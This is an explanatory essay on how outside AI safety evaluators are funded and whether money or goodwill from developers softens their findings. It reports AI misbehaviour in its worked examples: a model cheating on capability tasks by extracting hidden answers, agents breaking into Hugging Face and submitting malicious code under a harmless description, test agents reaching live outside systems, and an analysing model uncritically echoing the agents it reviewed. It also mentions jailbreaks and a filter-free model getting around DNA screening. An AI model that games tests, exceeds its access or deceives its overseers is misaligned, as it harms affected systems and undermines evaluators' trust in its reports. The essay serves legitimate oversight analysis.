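# How outside AI evaluators are funded, and whether they can publish bad news

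## Who tests AI models from outside, and what they need money for

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could escape the control of the people running it. They do most of this testing themselves, but they also let outside organizations, known as third-party evaluators, examine their models and check their safety claims. Some evaluators are charities, some are companies, and a few are government bodies.

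Outside evaluation is mostly voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the developer usually decides whom to let in, and the two sides negotiate a confidential contract about what the evaluator may examine and publish. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. Companies that sign it commit to independent outside evaluation, provided they can find a qualified evaluator. Meta had not signed as of January 2026.

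In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, lists three uses for outsiders. They can confirm that a developer ran its own tests properly, use different methods to check the developer's conclusion, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

### One model, from invitation to report

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is a good example because both sides published an account of the testing. One of the outside evaluators was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal specified information (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final model, the model's raw "chain of thought" (the text in which it works through a problem before answering), a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

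METR also received a "railfree" version of Sol, one without the filters and trained refusals that normally stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Evaluators want this version because they can't learn much about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio asked Sol to get genetic sequences past the screening that commercial DNA suppliers do. The launch version refused outright, but the railfree version found a known, though inconvenient, way around one screening program on the large majority of attempts.

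METR then ran its usual measurement. It gives a model software tasks that take people known amounts of time, and estimates how long a task can be before the model's chance of success drops to half. It calls this length the 50% time horizon. Sol spoiled the measurement by cheating. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on what to do about it:

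- Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.
- Throwing them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Its most important conclusion, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was testing.

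OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before METR could publish it. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions because of this review. It also wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's report came out on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations. For this preview, OpenAI published an early version of its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, and promised an update for the general release. The update, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), covers METR's work in one paragraph, which OpenAI labels as its own summary, with a link to the full report. The summary is reasonable and includes the main points, that Sol cheated unusually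 often and that METR did not trust the resulting measurement. OpenAI adds its own explanation, that the cheating may come from training meant to make the model more persistent. The summary leaves out the three estimates, which readers have to get from METR's report.

METR was one of several outside groups that tested this model. In the same card, OpenAI summarizes hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, deception tests by Apollo Research, and several kinds of test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute looked for "jailbreaks", ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. In every round of testing, often within hours, it found some that worked across many hacking requests. Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name in its account of their work, also spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks.

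Some outside evaluations cover more than a single model release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring software would notice. The newest kind of evaluation covers a whole company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

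### The main evaluators

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Beth Barnes founded it, according to Wikipedia's *METR* article. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it takes no payment from AI companies.

Apollo Research started in 2023 and focuses on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It offers a tool called Watcher for monitoring AI coding agents.

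FAR.AI is a nonprofit that tests how well safeguards withstand attempts to break them. Like Apollo, it accepts fees from developers under its own rules.

Irregular tests how well models can hack, including against current off-the-shelf software and hardware. SecureBio tests models on biology, using exam-style questions, laboratory-automation tasks and conversations with SecureBio's scientists. Transluce specializes in "white-box" work, which means studying a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

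The UK AI Security Institute's tests cover hacking, sabotage and the strength of safeguards, among other things. Brundage and colleagues single it out among government testers for how much it publishes about its methods and findings, though they still call the amount limited. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources.

In December 2025, eight private evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. The founders included METR, SecureBio and Transluce, but not Apollo, FAR.AI or Irregular. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which outside evaluations should take place.

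Dedicated safety evaluation is a small field. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that it probably had a few hundred full-time employees, including those in government. They estimated 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo, but gave no separate figures for FAR.AI, Irregular, SecureBio or Transluce. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

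Some of these numbers are already out of date. METR now lists 27 technical and 6 operations staff on its website, not counting its leadership and policy staff. The estimate for Apollo may also be low, since it has opened an office in San Francisco.

METR's finances have changed much more. The only 2025 budget figure found for this report comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a machine-written profile that deserves limited trust. It lists an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that the organization had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors often pay out commitments over several years, so this is not a yearly income. But if the profile is even roughly right, those commitments were more than eight times METR's 2025 budget.

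### What the money pays for

Hiring is probably the largest difficulty, because people who can design good tests of frontier models can usually get jobs building such models. Barnes wrote in an older fundraising post that METR competes directly with developers for staff, and that "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies limits how many people it can recruit. METR now offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, but unlike a nonprofit, a company can also pay its staff in shares.

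The timing of the work is also hard on a small employer. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model before release, and often get only days. An evaluator that wants to be ready for the next invitation has to keep paying its specialists and maintaining its tests in the meantime.

Evaluators also need money for computing. They run each test many times, since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The UK institute ran each of its simulated attacks on company networks ten times on Sol. Evaluators have to start again if they hit a software fault that shows up only after hours of running, or if the developer updates the model halfway through and makes the earlier results useless.

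Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists on its *Funders* page a $600,000 grant for computing from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Developers use computing on a much larger scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip just for an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At a dollar an hour, that search would have cost over $700,000, more than Epoch's grant.

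Evaluators also have to pay for model use. Companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses a great many tokens. Evaluators can pay less when the developer lets them use its models for free. METR makes "significant" use of free tokens, both for evaluations and for its research and engineering.

Security costs money too, since an evaluator may hold both a developer's secrets and an unreleased model. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Earlier in 2026, someone stole a METR access key for public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either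 incident.

The evaluator also has to keep the model inside the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access after a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner.

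### Where the money comes from

Brundage and colleagues say evaluators are usually funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Some also receive public money or investment, and free use of models reduces the cash they need to raise. The table lists the main evaluators that use each kind of support, and several appear more than once.

| Source | What the evaluator receives | Who uses it |
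|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | Payment from the company whose model it tests | Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Irregular |
| In-kind support | Something of value other than cash, chiefly free tokens or API credits | METR, with tokens from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon |
| Gifts | Donations and grants from foundations and individuals | METR, FAR.AI, SecureBio, Transluce |
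| Public money | A government budget, grant or contract | UK AI Security Institute; METR, through a small contract with the European AI Office and support from the UK institute |
| Investors | Capital in exchange for a share of the company | Irregular; also open to Apollo Research as a PBC |

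## How money can bend or silence a finding

Any supporter of an evaluator may care what it finds, even one that is not a developer. An evaluator is financially independent of a developer when neither the organization nor its staff stand to gain or lose much from what they publish about that developer. Possible gains and losses include money they only hope for and things of value other than money. Independence is a matter of degree, since many people who know enough to test AI models have some tie to the companies that build them.

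AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires more narrowly that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A company can influence an evaluator without controlling it, so AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the ban on control doesn't cover the developer's rivals. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. The more common worry is that money makes findings too lenient, but a rival with a stake might welcome bad news about OpenAI, so money can also make a finding harsher than the evidence supports.

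### How evaluators lose their independence

The crudest way to bend a finding is a contingent fee, whose size or existence depends on what the evaluator finds, such as a bonus if the model passes. Accountants have long banned these fees for audits. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), part of the international ethics code for accountants, bars firms from charging them directly or through an intermediary. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for the same rule for evaluators who work inside developers.

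An evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may believe that future work, or continued access to models, depends on favorable findings. Penny (2024), in *Elevating ethical standards*, describes two versions of this in auditing. Fear of losing the client can influence an auditor even if the client says nothing, which accountants call a self-interest threat. Or the client may threaten to drop the auditor over a critical opinion, which is an intimidation threat.

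The developer's choice of evaluator can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators use different methods, some of which find fewer problems than others. A developer that hires only the three that find the fewest will get mild reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests and on outside assessors that the companies select.

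An evaluator's staff can have money at stake even when the evaluator doesn't. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier developers, and that former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell at short notice. They would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a stricter rule, under which people stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company.

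Jobs can create conflicts of interest, as shares can. The question in AEF-1's checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just quit and people with an offer in hand. Bak-Coleman points to METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He links to METR's own disclosure section, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues against excluding everyone with prior connections to a frontier developer, because too few people have the expertise.

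Evaluators may also sell the same client other products or services, such as software or advice. They then depend on that client for more of their income, and may evaluate less strictly to protect the larger sale. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI evaluators, similarly, should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

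The remaining routes involve no payment for services. A developer may be able to withdraw free tokens or other in-kind support that an evaluator has come to rely on. Evaluators funded by gifts can depend on donors just as others depend on clients. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the industry through wealthy donors, their foundations, and staff who move back and forth between the industry and evaluators.

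### Where a finding gets lost

An unfavorable finding can be lost or softened at four points. The evaluator may never run the test, may run it but not write up the result, or may describe the result in softer words than the evidence supports. If the evaluator does write a frank report, the developer may block it.

Developers have a lot of control over which tests happen. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that they decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators can also choose to avoid a sensitive subject. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. This may simply be because culture is hard to measure, but readers can't tell, since there are no results to examine.

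Results can also go unreported after a test. An evaluator may decide that an awkward result was a fluke, or that it needs more work, and never do that work. Confidential contracts make this hard to notice. OpenAI didn't name four of the firms that attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask about anything those firms left out.

An evaluator can soften a finding without saying anything false. METR published all three of its estimates of Sol's time horizon. A more timid evaluator could have published only the lowest, 11 hours, with an accurate note on the method, and Sol would have looked much less capable.

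Blocking is the most visible of the four losses, at least to the people involved, because the developer has to decide to do it and the evaluator knows it happened, even if an NDA stops the evaluator from telling anyone. The other three can all happen inside the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on expert bias, which can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present their results, even without conscious intent. A count of blocked reports would therefore miss most of the ways money might affect findings.

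### The argument against developer-pays

The case against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators has five premises:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The developer would rather not see unfavorable findings published.
3. The evaluator expects an unfavorable finding to reduce its chance of getting more work.
4. The evaluator needs the work enough for this to affect what it does.
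5. Outsiders can't easily tell when the evaluator has gone easy.

If all five are true, evaluators under this arrangement will tend to publish milder findings than the evidence deserves.

AI companies pay some of the outside evaluators that test their models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but developers still decide whether it gets access to their models.

A developer has good reasons to want bad news in private, since it can fix a flaw before release, and a serious accident would hurt it more than a harsh memo. It has much less reason to want the same news published. Brundage and colleagues note that public reports of safety incidents can lead to a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure information and evaluators a reason to soften it. So even when an evaluator truthfully says that its clients welcome criticism, we learn little about what it can publish without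 risking its income.

The evidence for premise 3 is less direct. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators who compete for developers' business have an incentive to be lenient, and their main precedent is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank went to another that would. AI developers may not behave like those banks, but the premise only requires that evaluators fear losing the work, and a small organization with payroll to meet can fear that without much evidence.

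Premise 4 depends on the evaluator's finances. An evaluator with plenty of other income can afford to lose a contract, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as relatively small, and so vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

Accountants accept much of this argument but still let clients pay. According to IESBA, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. The audit firm must then judge whether the threat is small enough to accept. It helps if an independent body sets the fee or checks the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues note that other auditing fields have mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators, which partly offset the pressure. AI evaluation has very few of these safeguards, so someone could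 reasonably think that client payment works tolerably well in accounting and still distrust it in AI evaluation.

### Does reputation protect a finding?

The usual objection to premise 5 is that an evaluator depends on its reputation. Nobody will trust a report from an evaluator known to give in to developers, so the report is useless even to the developer that paid for it. Forum AI, which recruits prominent experts to evaluate AI, defends its own panel this way in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, arguing that the experts' public standing makes "quiet capture" harder because their reputations are at stake. Forum AI has an obvious interest in this argument, but it's a reasonable one.

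Credit-rating agencies had reputations to protect too, but they still gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed, and any damage to the agencies' reputations came too late to help those investors.

Reputation protects a finding when outsiders can discover fairly soon that the evaluator went easy, and can hurt the evaluator for it. Claims about what a released model can do meet the first condition quite well. If an evaluator reports that a model can't write working attack code, thousands of users can prove it wrong within days of the release. Judgments that rely on confidential evidence are much harder to check. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, for instance, largely have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed. Reputation puts even less pressure on evaluators to run a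 test in the first place, since hardly anyone will blame them for leaving one out.

Whether an evaluator loses funding for misleading people depends on who pays. Donors or governments who want the truth may drop an evaluator that misled them. Developers may not mind leniency as long as the public hasn't noticed it. If only one or two groups have the right expertise, readers may keep relying on an evaluator with a damaged reputation because they have no better option.

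### What it costs to publish

Some simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real evaluator.

Expected loss from publishing = yearly income × the client's revenue share × the rise in the chance of losing that client

Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million a year, 30% of it from one developer. There is a 10% chance that the developer will stop funding it anyway, and a 50% chance if the evaluator publishes a damaging finding. Publishing therefore raises the chance of losing the developer by 40 percentage points, and the expected loss is $10 million × 0.30 × 0.40, or $1.2 million. If the developer supplied only 10% of the income, the expected loss would be $0.4 million. These figures cover a single year, and the loss would be larger if the developer would otherwise have stayed longer.

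The risk of getting caught can deter an evaluator from softening a finding, and a smaller risk is enough when the client provides a smaller share of its revenue. Suppose getting caught would cost this evaluator half of its income from everyone else. With a 30% client, everyone else pays $7 million, so getting caught costs $3.5 million. Softening then makes financial sense unless the chance of getting caught is above about 34% (1.2 ÷ 3.5). With a 10% client, getting caught costs $4.5 million, and the chance only has to be above about 9% (0.4 ÷ 4.5).

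A 10% limit per client works only if the other clients don't mind the finding. Five developers could still supply half of an evaluator's $10 million income. Suppose a damaging report on one of them raised the chance of losing each of the five by 40 percentage points. The expected loss would be $2 million. Getting caught softening the report would cost $2.5 million, half of what the other clients pay, so softening it would make financial sense unless the chance of getting caught were above 80%. If the five also tend to leave together, the evaluator faces a real chance of losing half its income at once, which might well force it to close. A 10% limit on all developers combined would keep the expected loss at $0.4 million, even if every developer reacted the same way.

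A developer might be delighted to see a rival criticized. But it would also learn what the evaluator is willing to publish, and it might prefer a gentler evaluator for its own models. I don't think anyone can say in advance which reaction would be stronger, so it is safer to treat developers as a single group.

British audit rules now require an auditor to add up the fees from all companies with the same controlling party. Penny explains that this party could replace the auditor at all of them. According to Linklaters' *What do the FRC’s revised Ethical Standard and new ORITP Guidance mean*, the UK's audit regulator introduced the rule after finding problems in its inspections and enforcement cases. The large AI developers have no common owner, so the same rule wouldn't combine their fees, but the reason for it still applies if they would all stop funding an evaluator together. Readers should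 check whether an evaluator's cap on developer income, such as FAR.AI's, applies to each developer or to all of them combined.

### The 10% and 15% benchmarks

Financial auditing has for years had numerical limits on how much an auditor can depend on a client's fees. The table combines the international code with the UK limits from *Fee dependency limits*, a guide to the 2019 UK standard by the British accountancy body ICAEW. "Public-interest" clients are those whose accounts matter to a wide public, such as listed companies.

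| Rules | Type of client | Client's share of the firm's fees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA | Public-interest | Above 15% for two years in a row | The firm must consider an outside review before it issues its opinion |
| IESBA | Public-interest | Above 15% for five years in a row | The firm must normally stop auditing the client |
| IESBA | Other | Above 30% for five years in a row | The firm must consider an outside review |
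| UK | Listed or public-interest | Regularly above 10% | The firm should not accept or keep the client |
| UK | Other | Regularly above 15% | The firm should not accept or keep the client |

The UK rules also have lower warning levels, at 5% and 10%, above which the firm must disclose its dependence and take other precautions. For up to two years, a new firm may exceed the 15% limit for unlisted clients if an outsider reviews its work.

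Brundage and colleagues doubt that the 10% and 15% benchmarks fit AI. They argue that there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator may be unable to stay below either, and suggest that AI might need a higher threshold. An evaluator funded entirely by fees needs at least ten clients to keep each one's share of its income at or below 10%, and at least seven to keep it at or below 15%. It could find other customers, such as AI companies outside the frontier, or do other kinds of work. But other work can also create conflicts of interest, especially if the same developers are buying it.

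A higher threshold would make the rule easier to follow but would not reduce the pressure on the evaluator. The accountants' exception for hard cases seems more useful. Under the international code, a firm may keep a public-interest client past the fifth year if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, and if an outside accountant reviews the work each year before the opinion is issued. One reason that qualifies under the code is the lack of another viable firm to do the audit. AI evaluation seems to have much the same problem. A second evaluator could review the first one's draft before publication, if the developer's NDA allowed the two to share it.

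### Three hard cases

An evaluator that takes no cash from a developer but uses large amounts of its models for free would satisfy a ban on payments, but it could still have a lot to lose if the developer withdrew that free use. If the evaluator could easily buy the same use out of its own budget, the support is a convenience. If it would have to cancel projects, the free use is effectively income, and the evaluator should count it at market price when calculating the share of its revenue that comes from the developer. Early access to an unreleased model is different, because an evaluator can't buy it anywhere else. Even an evaluator that refuses all money and free use can worry that the developer won't invite it back.

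Next, suppose an evaluator charges a fixed fee, due whatever it finds, and both sides expect to renew the contract next year. The renewal may still depend on the findings. If it matters to the evaluator's budget and the developer decides on it after reading the report, the evaluator is not independent by the definition above. A three-year contract would help in the first two years and much less in the third, when renewal comes up again. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will stay funded even after unflattering conclusions, and a fixed fee for a single job doesn't give them that confidence.

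Finally, a donor might fund an evaluator while owning stock in the developer being evaluated. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. A donor who owns this stock could punish a grantee for a damaging report. Even if it didn't, the report could lower the value of the stock and leave the donor with less to give away.

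This effect is probably too small to matter for a routine test of one model, but it could be larger for a review of a whole company shortly before its shares go on sale. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and readers would need to know about those stakes to judge such a review. The evaluator could also ask for the whole grant in advance, so that a later fall in the share price couldn't shrink it.

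## Refusing developers' money

METR won't take cash from the companies whose models it tests, or gifts from their employees. *Why donate?*, METR's page for prospective donors, says the ban covers donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could get around the ban by asking a relative to give instead, or by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder recommends where the money should go.

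Free use of models is the big exception. METR accepts free tokens from developers, for its own research as well as for evaluations.

METR's separate conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the report they affect.

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. It also discloses that METR's need for good relations with AI companies influenced some of its decisions about the text.

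### How the rule tightened

METR used to be less strict about donations from AI lab employees. In an older fundraising post, it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these stayed below half of its funding. The post probably dates from 2025, because a reader replying to it described a grant that METR announced in October 2024 as last year's.

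METR's old limit of one half was high compared with the 10% of income that British auditors may regularly take from a listed client. It would have allowed almost $35.5 million of the roughly $71 million METR raised in 2026 to come from employees of the companies it was assessing. Employees aren't a single client, and those who give to METR probably want closer scrutiny of AI. But many own shares in their employer, so a damaging report could leave them with less to give, and readers can't check their motives.

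METR now refuses all of these gifts. It doesn't explain the change on its donation page or in its account of its funding. It may no longer need the money. It also now assesses whole companies as well as single models, and a report on a company could affect the value of employees' shares more than a report on a model.

The rule on company money seems to have changed less. In the older post, METR wrote only that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations, which did not rule out other kinds of company money. METR now states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". That covers its whole history, so it doesn't seem to have taken those other kinds either.

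Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on how frontier AI should be audited. Its funding rules are reportedly closer to METR's old ones. AVERI reportedly accepts API credits but no cash from AI developers, and has accepted donations from their employees. Those donations would matter more if AVERI moved from studying auditing in general to evaluating the donors' employers.

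### What donors have paid for

METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a group of funders housed at TED, the conference organization. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, which focused on AI agents that act on their own, while RAND worked mainly on misuse.

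METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than four times its share of the Canary money. It plans to spend the money on work including assessing risks, investigating incidents and testing the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. Even if donors spread the payments over three years, METR would receive nearly $24 million a year, almost three times the 2025 budget in Impala's profile, though the profile may be wrong.

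Between March and June 2026, METR produced the Frontier Risk Report, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for use by others, including at least one government unit. METR credits donors' support for its hiring in those months, when it added researchers and an experienced chief operating officer and made some contractors full-time staff.

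So an evaluator can refuse developers' money and still grow large. Epoch AI, which also measures AI, has donor support on this scale too. It lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support. A new evaluator might find it much harder to raise such sums. METR had been testing models since 2022 and had worked with most of the leading developers before it raised the $71 million.

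### What METR gains by refusing

In the formula from the previous section, the expected loss from publishing depends on the client's share of the evaluator's income. Each developer's share of METR's cash income is zero. If a developer stops working with METR after a harsh report, METR loses access and free tokens, but it can still pay its staff.

A complete ban is also easier for readers to check than a cap. To check METR's rule, they only need to know whether any developer paid METR, whereas to check that an evaluator keeps each client below 10% of its income, they would need to know its total income and how much each client paid.

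Donations also let METR study questions that developers probably wouldn't pay for. Its randomized trial of experienced open-source programmers found that they systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells such tools has little reason to commission a study like that. Reports that cover several competitors would also be awkward to sell, since each company would wonder what the others had paid for.

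METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had paid nothing, and it's hard to know whether METR would have written a milder review for a fee. Even without paying, Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

### What the free tokens are worth

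The Hugging Face investigation is the best available evidence of how much METR relies on free model use. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, under contract to METR, spent parts of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Three people couldn't read all of this, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis.

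The $400,000 of credits that METR used is about 5% of the yearly budget in Impala's profile, but only a little over half a percent of the $71 million in new commitments. METR could now afford to buy this much model use, at least occasionally. Other donors might help too, since the $600,000 computing grant that Epoch received in July 2026 would cover one and a half investigations of this size.

But the $400,000 figure is for one unusually demanding investigation. METR calls its free tokens "significant" without giving their yearly value. A yearly figure for each developer would show whether any one company supplies a large share of METR's total support.

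The purpose of the tokens matters as well as their value. A developer that provides tokens for a test of its own model is roughly like a company giving its auditors a room and access to its files. METR would have little use for those tokens without the test. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. Developers have supported METR in this way for years. METR reported in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had provided compute credits for research on evaluations when it had no formal agreements with them. With its new money, METR could start paying for the tokens it uses in general work and accept free ones only for testing the company that provides them, though it would then have less to spend on staff.

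OpenAI gave METR two kinds of access that ordinary customers can't buy, so even a well-funded evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission. It initially let METR process 40 million tokens a minute, and later raised the limit to 180 million and then to 400 million. At the original limit, the heaviest parts of the analysis could have taken ten times as long, and METR had only a few days on site. OpenAI also let METR use Sol without its filters for hacking content, which had been interfering with METR's work. METR called this access crucial.

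METR also had to use an OpenAI model, Sol, to investigate OpenAI's models. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model made up nearly all the rest. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed that problem, but it couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it elsewhere.

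A bias like this could make a report too lenient even if everyone at OpenAI and METR wanted it to be accurate. Paying for the tokens wouldn't have fixed it, because METR would still have needed a different company's model to check Sol's work, and probably OpenAI's permission to show that model its confidential transcripts.

### Dependence without money

Developers' goodwill may matter more to METR than their tokens. METR acknowledges in the Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Its researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions.

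METR deserves credit for this rare admission, which also shows how an evaluator can come under pressure from a developer that doesn't pay it. The motive isn't necessarily selfish, because the public would learn less about future incidents if developers stopped inviting investigators in. But readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had cared less about being invited back.

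METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) depended on goodwill in much the same way. In it, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for joining a process that gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. All of this could be harder to get next time if one of the companies regretted taking part.

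Like METR, an evaluator that charges for its work needs developers' goodwill, but it also needs their fees. METR's refusal to take developers' money therefore removes a source of pressure, though it doesn't make METR fully independent.

### Should charities pay to test rich companies' products?

OpenAI drew on METR's Hugging Face investigation for its own report on the incident, and donors paid for the researchers' time. It seems odd for charities to cover this cost for one of the world's best-funded companies when the same donations could have gone to research that no company would pay for.

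Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms to look promising. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries.

Donors could reply that they are paying for something the public needs. OpenAI can commission a private investigation whenever it wants, but the public gets nothing from it. Besides tokens, OpenAI contributed its researchers' time and additional data. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and after the team's first visit, OpenAI twice invited it back to answer its questions and give it more data.

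I find this reply only partly convincing, since the company also benefits and could easily afford its share. But even if developers should bear the cost, it doesn't follow that they should choose their own evaluators and pay them directly. If developers had to pay into a common fund that someone else controlled, they would cover the cost of testing without being able to reward a lenient evaluator.

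### Can donors match the companies' salaries?

METR's recent hiring suggests that donors can cover competitive base salaries, but they can't match the shares a developer offers. For a researcher choosing between METR and a developer, the shares may be worth far more than any difference in salary.

Charging developers wouldn't necessarily solve this. An evaluator would have to persuade the companies bidding for its staff to pay fees high enough to close the gap. If it became a company, it could offer shares, but then it would have investors to satisfy.

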